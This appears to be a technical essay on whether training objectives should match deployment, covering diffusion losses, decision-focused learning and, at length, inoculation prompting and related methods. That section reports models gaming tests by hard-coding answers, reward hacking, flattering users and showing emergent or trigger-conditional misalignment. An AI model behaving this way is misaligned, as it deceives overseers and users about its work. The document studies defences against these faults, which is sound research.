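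Diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps, provide a different case. In training, the developer mixes a real image with noise $\epsilon$ at a random level $t$ to get a noisy image $x_t$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ tries to predict the noise. A bound on the probability of real images gives a loss for this task, with a different weight for each noise level. Ho, Jain and Abbeel removed the weights in 2020, which left

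$$L_{\mathrm{simple}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

where $x_0$ is the original image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the simplified loss gave a slightly worse bound, 3.75 bits per dimension against 3.70. But the images were much better. Their Fréchet distance from real images, a common measure of quality on which lower is better, was 3.17, compared with 13.51 for the weighted loss. The original weights favour removing noise that is already faint, while the simplified loss leaves more of the network's capacity for heavy noise, where the task is harder.

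The simplified loss is justified mainly by the better images it produces. A defender of matching could fairly reply that this loss may be closer to the real goal than the bound was, since users look at the images and never ask for their probabilities. But the loss doesn't measure how an image looks, and training with it never runs the step-by-step process that generates images at deployment.

### Learning the distribution and deciding later

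Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised solving the problem at hand directly when data are limited, without first solving a more general one. This advice supports matching the training objective to the deployment objective. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) treats classification, regression and density estimation as separate problems, each with its own loss. Density estimation, which means learning how probable every outcome is, is the most general of these. A spam filter only has to determine whether $\eta$, the probability that an email is spam, is above or below 1/2, so a model of how people write email would include much that the filter doesn't need.

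In decision theory, a good decision depends on how likely the outcomes are and how good or bad each would be. A developer can train a model to estimate the probabilities without knowing how the outcomes will be valued. Suppose a bank's model gives a payment a 30% chance of being fraudulent. If a missed fraud costs 10 and a manual check costs 1, the bank should check every payment with a probability above 10%, including this one. If the cost of a check rises to 5, the threshold rises to 50%, and the bank should let the payment through. The bank can use the same model in both cases, whereas a classifier trained only to output "check" or "don't check" at the first set of costs would need retraining.

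Training a model directly for its goal can work worse than training it on a different objective when data is scarce. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared logistic regression, which learns to predict the label from the input, with naive Bayes, which models inputs and labels together. Logistic regression had lower error given enough data, but naive Bayes could approach its own, higher error limit with far fewer examples. Naive Bayes assumes that the features of an input are independent within each class, which is rarely true, so modeling inputs and labels together can be the better choice for a small dataset even when the model is wrong.

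Machine translation has a well-developed method for deciding later, called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The developer trains the model in the ordinary way to give probabilities to translations. At deployment, the system chooses the translation $h$ that is most similar, on average, to the others that the model considers plausible:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{h}\;\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,u(h,y)$$

The function $u$ measures how similar two translations are, and the system estimates the sum from samples. In the German sentence "Er saß auf der Bank", "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial institution. Suppose $u$ is 1 for identical translations, 0.8 for different wordings of the same meaning and 0.2 for different meanings.

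| Translation | Probability | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| He sat on the bank | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| He sat on the bench | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| He was sitting on the bench | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| He was seated on the bench | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The most probable translation is wrong because the probability of the right meaning is split among three wordings. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses "He sat on the bench", which scores very slightly higher than the next wording. Majority voting is the special case of this method in which $u$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others.

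The matched alternative, minimum risk training, puts the similarity measure $u$ into the training loss. This avoids the extra computation that minimum Bayes risk decoding needs at deployment, where comparing 100 samples with one another takes thousands of calls to $u$. But minimum Bayes risk decoding lets the developer switch to a better similarity measure without retraining the model.

A later decision can do better than a perfectly matched policy. In the earlier example with two candidate answers, A and B, the best policy for two independent samples succeeds only 76% of the time because it sometimes gives the same answer twice. A system that has the two probabilities can submit A and then B, and always succeed. Submitting different answers is easy when they are short, but harder when the model writes out its reasoning and the system has to group the texts by their answers.

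### The theorem on estimation and decision cost

Operations research, the study of decisions such as routing and stock control, has a precise account of when each approach wins. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, consider a decision $w$ with a known cost $c(w,z)$ that depends on an uncertain outcome $z$. The developer has $n$ past outcomes, drawn from an unknown distribution $P$, and a family of models $P_\theta$. Let $w_\theta$ be the decision that would be best if $P_\theta$ were true. There are two ways to fit $\theta$:

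- **Estimation** chooses the $\theta$ that makes the past outcomes most probable, then takes the decision $w_\theta$. Next-token training fits a language model in the same way.
- **Decision-cost fitting** chooses the $\theta$ whose decision would have cost least in the past, by minimising $\frac1n\sum_i c(w_\theta,z_i)$. This is the matching principle.

They compare the two by regret, the expected cost of a decision minus the lowest expected cost possible:

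$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_P[c(w,z)]-\min_{w'}\mathbb{E}_P[c(w',z)]$$

If the model is well-specified, the regret of both methods falls in proportion to $1/n$, but in the limit of large $n$, the probability that $nR$ exceeds any given threshold is never higher for estimation than for decision-cost fitting. This is because regret near the best decision grows with the square of the error in $\theta$, and when the model is right, maximum likelihood gives the smallest variance in $\theta$ that large samples allow. The proof also assumes that the expected cost is smooth, that a single value of $\theta$ is best, and that the optimiser gets very close to it.

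If the model is misspecified, the order reverses. The two regrets approach constants instead of zero, and the constant for decision-cost fitting is never larger than the one for estimation. With enough data, decision-cost fitting finds the best decision that any model in the family implies, while estimation finds the model closest to the truth in KL divergence, which may imply a worse decision.

### Ordering stock

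Both results show up in a standard stock-ordering problem. A bakery decides each morning how many loaves to make. Each unsold loaf costs $h$, and each loaf of unmet demand costs $b$. The best number to make is the $b/(b+h)$ quantile of demand, which is the median when the two costs are equal.

Suppose demand really is Gaussian, with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and an unknown mean $\theta$, and the costs are equal. For a Gaussian, the median equals the mean, so the bakery should order $\theta$. Estimation uses the sample mean of past demand, which has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Decision-cost fitting looks for the order that would have cost least on past days, and that is the sample median. In large samples, the variance of a median is $1/(4nf^2)$, where $f$ is the density of demand at the true median. For a Gaussian, $f=1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so

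$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{sample median})\approx\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\approx1.57\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Decision-cost fitting therefore needs about 157 days of data to do as well as estimation with 100. If $\sigma$ is 20 loaves and the bakery has 25 days of data, the typical error is 4 loaves for estimation and 5 for decision-cost fitting. The median is less precise because it depends only on whether each day's demand was above or below the order, not by how much. The disadvantage grows when the costs are unequal. If running short costs five times as much as an unsold loaf, the ratio of variances is 2.2.

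Now suppose demand is skewed, with many quiet days and a few very busy ones, but the bakery still fits a Gaussian. If demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 loaves, its median is 69.3. With estimation, the bakery's order approaches 100 as it collects more data, and even with unlimited data its expected cost stays about 6% above the minimum. With decision-cost fitting, the order approaches 69.3, which minimizes expected cost even though it badly underestimates average demand.

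Milder skew produces a result between these two. The middle row of the table uses a gamma distribution, which has a slightly longer right tail than a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation.

| True demand, mean 100 | Best order | Estimation approaches | Decision-cost fitting approaches | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Estimation |
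| Gamma, standard deviation 20 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.7 | Estimation up to about 125 days, then decision-cost fitting |
| Exponential | 69.3 | 100 | 69.3 | Decision-cost fitting, from about three days |

If demand follows a gamma distribution, the Gaussian model is wrong, but it causes an error of only 1.3 loaves. For about the first four months, random variation in the median does more harm.

Elmachtoub and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five products and only 10 to 50 observations. Estimation did best when the model had the correct standard deviations. As they gradually replaced these with wrong ones, the order of the methods gradually reversed, until estimation did worst. They also warn that a correct model may need so many parameters that a simpler, wrong one does better with limited data.

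### When the model is nearly right

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) derives finite-sample bounds and shows that estimation can still be better than matching at avoiding large regrets when the model is only slightly wrong. The paper calls the 2023 theorem "discontinuous" because the preferred method changes as soon as the model is wrong by any amount. Taken literally, that theorem would almost always favour matching, since no real model is exactly right.

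In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare the model's error with the sampling noise in the data, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Estimation has the lowest regret when the model's error is much smaller than the noise, and decision-cost fitting beats estimation when the error is much larger. When the two are about the same size, which they consider the most relevant case, either method can win because estimation has less variance and decision-cost fitting has less bias.

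The kind of error also matters. If demand is Gaussian and running short costs the bakery as much as overstocking, assuming the wrong standard deviation does no harm, because the best order under the model is still the mean. The same mistake changes the order if running short costs five times as much as overstocking. Lan and colleagues give a general condition under which errors have almost no effect on the decision.

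Decision-focused learning applies the matching principle to larger problems, in which a model predicts unknown quantities and a solver uses the predictions to choose a plan. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. A straight line fitted by least squares predicts the second cost fairly well overall but crosses 1 in the wrong place. A line that fits worse overall but crosses 1 in the right place leads to better choices.

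The advantage can extend to details of the decision procedure. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) compares two methods for transportation problems. Both make plans that allow for errors in the predicted costs, but only one is trained with that allowance in place. The two performed about equally on the smaller problems when the true costs were linear, as in the model. When the costs were nonlinear, the method trained with the allowance made better plans, even though its predictions were less accurate.

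Yet decision-focused learning usually needs a surrogate too. If the predicted cost of the second route falls from 1.4 to 1.3, the driver still takes the first, so the decision loss doesn't change. Liu shows that for linear problems the gradient of this loss is zero almost everywhere, as it is when the loss counts classification errors. Researchers therefore train on smoother losses.

Training a model partly on ordinary prediction loss can also improve its decisions, even when it will be judged only on those decisions. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that the gradients of the prediction loss and the decision loss usually conflicted in a budget-allocation problem, and that the decision gradient was often about 100 times smaller. Their method starts with a direction halfway between the two gradients, and one version then moves gradually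 towards the decision gradient. The method led to better decisions than competing methods on three problems.

### Which side language models fall on

Next-token training and supervised fine-tuning are forms of estimation, while training for pass@64 or best-of-N is closer to decision-cost fitting. If a language model were well-specified, the theorem would suggest learning the distribution of text as well as possible and then improving the decoding procedure. But Lan and colleagues say that exact specification is rare even for ordinary statistical models, and language models drift when they continue their own text, which suggests that they are no exception. Read literally, the theorem therefore favors training language models on the objective they are deployed with.

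Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so sampling noise is very small and even a slight model misfit could matter more. Larger models reduce the misfit, though, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Pretraining also has no single decision loss to match, because people will use the model for thousands of different tasks. In post-training, the developer usually has a clearer goal but far less data. InstructGPT's supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, and at that scale estimation could work better even with a misspecified model.

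It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to language models. It assumes a single best setting of the parameters, but many settings of a large network produce the same behaviour. Training also normally stops well short of the optimum. Some errors in the learned distribution may be harmless too. For example, a model's estimate of how often people use a phrase can be wrong without changing which answer wins a majority vote.

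The experiments on mathematics problems do not settle the matter. Training for 64 attempts improved results, as one would expect if language models were misspecified. But ordinary fine-tuning can cause overconfidence, so the fault could lie in a poor estimate of the distribution rather than in the model family. Both models also drew their 64 answers by independent sampling. A developer who favours later decisions would first try to improve that procedure, for instance by reducing repeated answers.

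## The case for mismatch on purpose: training in one configuration, deploying in another

Some alignment researchers deliberately train a model in one configuration and deploy it in another, which they call train-deploy mismatch. They do this because the training feedback may be wrong. A grader may reward code that passes the tests by cheating, or raters may prefer flattery, and a model trained on such feedback learns the fault along with the skill. The researchers hope that the skill will carry over to deployment and the fault will not. Developers who train on a surrogate loss usually have a different reason, which is that they trust the goal but doubt that training can optimise it directly.

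Several seemingly unrelated methods train a model in one configuration and deploy it in another. A developer can train a model normally and add a steering vector for honesty at deployment, or train it with instructions to cheat and remove them afterward. Even a final round of honesty training counts, because the model learns its skills earlier, when it is less honest than the version users meet.

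### Sampler, learner and target

One network can play three roles. The sampler produces the responses in the training data, the learner is the configuration in which the developer computes gradients, and the target is the configuration that users will get.

| Method | Sampler | Learner | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The model | The model | The model |
| Steering at deployment | The model | The model | The model with an honesty vector |
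| Later honesty training | The model before it | The model before it | The model after it |
| Inoculation prompting | Usually stored demonstrations | The model with a prompt asking for the fault | The model without that prompt |
| Recontextualization | The model with a prompt discouraging the fault | The model with a prompt permitting it | The model with an ordinary prompt |
| Preventative steering | Usually stored demonstrations | The model with a vector for the fault | The model without the vector |

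In ordinary reinforcement learning, every update under a flawed reward directly changes the configuration users will get, which risks overoptimisation. With a mismatch, the deployed configuration changes only because it shares parameters with the one being trained. A model that had learned exactly when its grader would miss a cheat might lose that ability once its prompt or activations changed. The developer also only has to keep good behaviour reasonably likely under a flawed grader, rather than almost certain, and have some way of bringing it out at deployment.

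The price is a trade-off that may be unavoidable. The learner should be close to the sampler, because a model learns best from responses it might have written itself. The sampler should be close to the target, so that the feedback concerns the behaviour users will see. But the learner has to differ from the target, or the fault will carry over. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between two distributions over responses, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. Then

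$$d(\text{learner},\text{target})\le d(\text{learner},\text{sampler})+d(\text{sampler},\text{target})$$

If the learner cheats on 90% of problems and the target on 10%, they are at least 0.8 apart, so the sampler must be at least 0.4 from one of them.

The tension disappears if the two configurations behave alike on the training problems and differ only on other inputs. Such configurations would help with a different danger, that a model behaves well throughout training and badly once deployed. But a developer would probably have to train the model specially to create them.

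### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting is the best-studied of these methods. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper that shares the title *Inoculation Prompting* with the one by Wichers and colleagues, demonstrated it on a harmless case in which every training response has two traits and the developer wants only one:

1. Take school mathematics questions and rewrite the answers in Spanish and in capital letters.
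2. Add the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, leaving the questions and answers as they are. (A system prompt is a standing instruction at the start of a conversation.)
3. Fine-tune GPT-4.1 on these examples in the ordinary way.
4. Remove the prompt and test the model on unrelated questions.

Without the added prompt, the model learned both traits. With it, the model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals. A prompt asking for capitals had the opposite effect, and the model kept the Spanish.

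The likely explanation is that the prompt leaves the model less to learn about Spanish. Suppose the model starts an answer in Spanish with probability $p=0.01$. The loss on that choice is $-\log p=4.6$, and if $p=\sigma(s)$ for some internal score $s$, gradient descent raises $s$ in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.99. If the prompt has already raised $p$ to 0.99, the loss and $1-p$ are both about 0.01, so training raises $s$ much less. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the gradient toward learning those remains.

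The same method works when the traits appear in separate examples. GPT-4.1 was trained on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, and then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

The more serious application is to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humanity. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, although the models still learned the narrow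 behaviour.

The wording of the prompt mattered. For insecure code, a prompt describing the model's code as often having subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Another test used 6,000 insecure examples with a trigger phrase and 6,000 secure examples without it. A prompt describing a model that turns evil in response to "an unusual token" stopped the phrase from working as a trigger, even though the prompt never named the phrase. Just calling the model evil was much less effective.

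Wichers and colleagues tested four settings in which the demonstrations taught a skill together with a fault. In one, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and is always right, so a model trained on these conversations may learn to agree with whatever the user says as well as to calculate divisors. The other settings involved code that hard-codes the answers to tests, restaurant reviews with a misleading clue to the rating, and abusive replies in online debates. Inoculation, which changes the training prompt, reduced the fault in each setting without much loss of the skill. It also worked better than training normally and adding a cautionary prompt at deployment.

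Prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model tended to inoculate better. The correlation was noisy, but it lets a developer compare candidate prompts before training. Strong prompts can be hard to find because safety-trained models may refuse to misbehave. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many of its prompts failed to bring out the unwanted trait, possibly for this reason. The best of its ten prompts asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

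Wichers and colleagues list other limits. The developer must know the fault in advance, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and some inoculated models became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) later reused the coding task with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Without inoculation, the model hard-coded answers on 96.3% of held-out problems. With a variant of inoculation that mixes in some clean examples, the rate was 4.9%, and 65.4% of the model's answers were correct code.

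Frontier developers already use the method. Anthropic applied it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, but Africa and Holmes cite other work in which it gave only partial protection against reward hacking itself.

### Changing the prompt between sampling and learning

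Recontextualization adapts the idea to data that the model generates. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the developer then trains it on those answers under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. With $s$ for the sampling prompt, $\ell$ for the learning prompt and $A(y)$ for how much better than average the grader scores response $y$, a reinforcement learning version follows the gradient

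$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s)}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\ell)\big]$$

In a coding task, the sampling prompt $s$ might tell the model to write a general solution, while the training prompt $\ell$ might say that special-casing the tests is fine. Sampling under $s$ reduces the number of cheats in the data. If some cheats still earn a high score, training under $\ell$ teaches the model to associate them with permission to cheat. The model also trains on honest solutions paired with that permission, which should make its honesty more robust. But because the model is trained under a different prompt from the one used to sample the responses, the training becomes more off-policy the more the choice of prompt affects behaviour.

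*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach to weak feedback. Inoculation tries to stop the flawed part of the feedback from affecting deployed behaviour, whereas evaluation-conditioned training labels examples with the kind of evaluation behind them, so that the model can learn how behaviour should change as evaluation gets stronger. The evidence for it so far is two deliberately small experiments.

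### Preventative steering and the study of mechanisms

Preventative steering replaces the training prompt with a steering vector. The developer collects responses that show a trait, such as malice, and responses that show its opposite, then averages the model's activations over each set. The difference between the averages is a vector $v$ that points towards the trait. During training, the developer adds it to the activations $h$ at one layer,

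$$\tilde h=h+\epsilon v$$

and removes it at deployment. The number $\epsilon$ sets the strength.

Pushing a model towards malice in training can make it less malicious later. In a simplified picture, the malicious data fit best when the activation has a component of 3 along $v$, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training raises the component towards 3. If the developer adds 4 during training, the component starts at 4, and training lowers it by 1 to reach the best fit. When the developer removes the vector, the component is −1, so the model is slightly less malicious than at the start.

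Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared this method with inoculation prompting, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on malicious responses and had a judge score its answers for malice from 0 to 100. They also measured how much each defence interfered with learning a harmless trait, writing in capitals, and chose settings at which the two interfered to a similar degree. At those settings, the model used capitals about half the time, compared with 99% without a defence.

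| Training | Moderately malicious data | Highly malicious data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.3 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 2.0 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 |

The two methods prevented about the same amount of malice, but they differed on models that were already malicious. When such a model was trained further on the highly malicious data, steering left its malice score 61 points lower than undefended training did, while inoculation changed it by less than 1 point. In a milder case, inoculation with a single fixed prompt reduced the score by 5 points, compared with 28 for steering.

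To find out why, Grant and colleagues measured whether each training update pushed the activations towards or away from the malice vector. Undefended training pushed towards it. Steering reversed the push, as in the simplified picture, while inoculation brought it close to zero. When they forced the push in either direction, malice changed as expected. But the push can't be the whole mechanism, because deleting that part of the gradient only weakened steering's protection and left inoculation's intact. Inoculation prompts also lowered the loss on the malicious text, consistent with the explanation above, whereas steering could raise it at strengths that still protected the model.

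### The unwanted trait can return

Inoculation makes a trait conditional on a prompt, so users may be able to trigger the trait with their own prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Misaligned answers returned when they restored that prompt, as expected given its wording, but also under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The innocent prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

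In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers consistent with the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs. But when the same prompt appeared at test time, the model gave its name as Hitler close to 100% of the time, far more often than without inoculation. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under very similar wording, so results from one prompt don't reliably predict results from another.

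The wording of a prompt also does not reliably predict whether it will act as a trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models on five kinds of bad advice. Misalignment averaged 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. They tried many other prompts and measured how closely the model's internal state before answering resembled its state during training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts. In the capitals experiment, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer who screens out prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt could miss many of the dangerous ones.

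Behaviour tied to a special marker can leak in the same way. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learn to associate bad behaviour with a special quarantine token at an earlier stage of training. Negating the prompt, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still triggered the behaviour, though results varied widely between runs.

Conditional misalignment can also occur without deliberate mismatch. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, with no inoculation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when they had to fit a template like those in code. A developer who trains normally on imperfect data may therefore have the same hidden problem without knowing which prompts to check.

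Training a model on data written by itself or a similar model seems to reduce the misalignment that an inoculation prompt later brings out. When GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment in about 12% of answers, compared with about 22% when another model had written them. With the self-written answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt had no effect. Not every model benefited. Including the model's written reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both features, so the results from stored demonstrations may overstate the risk there.

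### Wanted traits and fixed prompts

If every example of a skill comes with the inoculation prompt, the data contain no evidence that the model should use the skill without it. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the Spanish prompt impaired GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, but not Qwen's. Grant and colleagues found that a single fixed prompt almost completely prevented malice but also blocked learning of the capitals.

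This raises a doubt about how to measure inoculation. A model trained with any fixed prompt and then tested without it faces a change of context, which may weaken everything it learned. Some of the apparent protection could come from this change rather than from the prompt's meaning, as Africa and Holmes also note, drawing on earlier work.

Controls suggest that, in some settings, protection comes mostly from the meaning of the prompt or steering vector. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, models trained with random sentences or neutral instructions kept 95% to 97% of the malice of an undefended model. A steering vector of the right size but a random direction was just as ineffective. Puzzlingly, some prompts asking for flattery protected against malice nearly as well as prompts about malice. Context also had an effect, since most of the malice that survived inoculation or steering disappeared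 when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. A fair test therefore needs an irrelevant prompt as a control and should measure the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one.

Models can also misapply what they learn in one context to another, even when every training example is good. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on appropriate advice, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after. Training on advice to share research data had a similar effect on answers to questions about private data.

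Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. They trace it to the model's internal representations of the two kinds of question, which were already similar before training, so an update for one also affected the other. This is a problem for deliberate mismatch, which depends on the model separating contexts where the developer wants it to. Adding up to four times as much general safety data did not reliably help, but adding examples from the affected domain did.

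### Repairs

Varying a prompt's wording stops a wanted trait from becoming tied to that prompt, but it can do the same for an unwanted trait. In Grant and colleagues' tests on flattery, undefended training produced a score of 94.1. Single fixed prompts lowered the score to 5.6 on average, but drawing at random from three prompts lowered it only to 41.1. With more prompts, each one becomes a less reliable signal that the trait is coming, so the model is more likely to learn the trait generally.

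Selective inoculation trains the model to distinguish when the inoculated behavior applies from when it doesn't. In *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues keep the inoculation prompt on suspect examples and train on clean ones under a variety of other prompts, including ordinary prompts and negations of the inoculation prompt. For example, to teach a model to answer in French but not in all capitals, they pair some normally capitalized French answers with an ordinary prompt and others with an instruction not to use all capitals.

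Clean examples amounting to 5% of the data were enough when the developers repeated them to fill a quarter of the training positions. Across five settings, this reduced leakage of the bad trait, under prompts that did not ask for it, to about the level of a model trained only on clean data, and it preserved more of the wanted trait than uniform inoculation did. Putting the inoculation prompt on clean examples by mistake did little damage, but the bad trait quickly returned when bad examples were given ordinary prompts, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is in doubt.

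The exact inoculation prompt still works as a trigger after this. Africa and Holmes replace it with a new token that users cannot type. They first teach the token's meaning to a frozen model, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then use the token as the whole inoculation prompt and remove it before deployment. On a dataset of reckless sports advice, typing an English inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time in a selectively inoculated Qwen model, but only 0.1% of the time in one trained with the token. But the method failed on flattery and harassment. It also hides the trait without deleting it, and an attacker with access to the model's weights could recover much of it in two of the three model families.

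Consistency training tries to remove the trigger by making the model behave the same way with and without it. Let $x$ be an ordinary prompt and $x'$ the same prompt with the inoculation instruction added. The model answers $x$, and the developer then trains it to give that answer to $x'$ by minimising

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x'),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

In tests on three open models, about 200 such examples removed nearly all the misalignment that the inoculation prompt had been triggering. The mismatch can therefore be temporary, protecting the target while the model learns from flawed data, until a short final stage removes the mismatch.

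The danger is that the ordinary answer may itself be bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on models they had deliberately trained to have faults. The method above reduced reward hacking by 48.5 percentage points on average and emergent misalignment by 17.5. But flattery rose by 10 points on average, and by 18.8 under a version that matches internal activations instead of answers. These models already flattered users under ordinary prompts, so training spread the fault to more contexts.

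Africa and Mani suggest that flattery is stable across prompts, while reward hacking is more brittle. In other tests, self-generated labels increased flattery by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models but had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned versions. For an inoculated model, consistency training should therefore be safest after the developer has checked that the model's answers under ordinary prompts are good, and the developer should test for flattery afterwards.

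### What this means for the matching principle

The case for deliberate mismatch applies only when the feedback rewards something the developer doesn't want. Training and deploying in the same configuration then gives users the fault along with the skill. When the feedback is reliable, as it is with a good mathematics checker, the developer has no fault to inoculate against, and a special training prompt could tie the skill to a context that deployment lacks.

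A defender of matching could claim inoculation as an example of matching. If a prompt asks for a general solution and the demonstrated response cheats, the response doesn't follow the prompt. Changing the prompt to ask for cheating fixes this, so the model learns to follow instructions accurately and can do so again at deployment, when the instruction is different. This explains well why an accurate description of the fault works better than an irrelevant prompt. It explains preventative steering less well, since a vector is not an instruction and steering can make the training data harder for the model to predict.

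So these methods disprove the principle only as a rule without exceptions. The exception could cover most open-ended tasks, but only for faults that the developer can identify in advance, and several of the repairs work by restoring a closer match between training and deployment. Selective inoculation adds clean examples under ordinary prompts, and the remedy for context confusion is data from the domain where the model will be used. Wichers and colleagues judged inoculation on coding problems against a model trained without the cheating examples. A developer who can remove the fault from the data in this way has little need for a mismatch.

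## Which quantity a deployed language model uses

Most deployed language models generate text by sampling, which does not use a response's average log-probability per token. SimPO's case against DPO depends on the premise that this average is approximately what guides generation, which would mean that SimPO trains on the quantity used in deployment and DPO does not.

### What sampling does with probabilities

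A model that samples draws one token from its next-token distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The chance of getting a particular response is therefore the product of its token probabilities. Suppose two responses to the same prompt have these log-probabilities, with the end token counted:

| Response | Average per token | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
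| 5 tokens | −1.0 | −5 | 0.0067 |
| 20 tokens | −0.5 | −10 | 0.000045 |

SimPO's reward puts the 20-token response first. Plain sampling produces the 5-token response $e^5$, or about 148, times as often.

Developers usually adjust the distribution before sampling. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a number $T$ that changes each next-token probability $p_i$ to

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

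A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Temperature makes the probability of a response depend on the alternatives at each step as well as on the response's own tokens. If the model has only two options for every token, each token of the 20-token response is the more likely option, with probability about 0.61, and each token of the 5-token response is the less likely option, with probability about 0.37.

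| Temperature | How often the short response appears, relative to the long one |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 148 times as often |
| 0.9 | 84 times |
| 0.7 | 17 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| Greedy decoding | never |

Meng and colleagues ran their AlpacaEval 2 tests at three of these temperatures: 0.9 for the Llama 3 models, 0.7 for Mistral-Base and 0.5 for Mistral-Instruct. In this example, lowering the temperature brings the output closer to the response with the highest average, but that depends on the alternatives. Greedy decoding can also miss a response that has both the highest average and the highest total. If the tokens in one two-token response have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and those in another have 0.4 and 0.9, greedy decoding picks the 0.6 token first and so never produces the second response, which is twice as probable overall.

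Even a method that trains on the model's own samples can use different sampling settings in training than in deployment. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sampled from the 200 most likely tokens at temperature 1.0 in training, but from the 50 most likely at temperature 0.7 in testing.

### Where the average does matter

Beam search is the decoding method that best fits SimPO's premise. At each step, it keeps the few partial responses with the highest total log-probability. Partial responses at the same step have the same length, so dividing by length can't change their order. It can change the order of finished responses, which may differ in length. In the first example, the search would select the 5-token response if it used the total and the 20-token response if it used the average.

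The average is also useful for scoring answers the model is given, as in a multiple-choice test. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure how strongly a model favours a known answer. None of these uses requires the model to generate text from the average, and *MARS* (2024) notes that the length-normalised score "does not correspond to an actual probability distribution".

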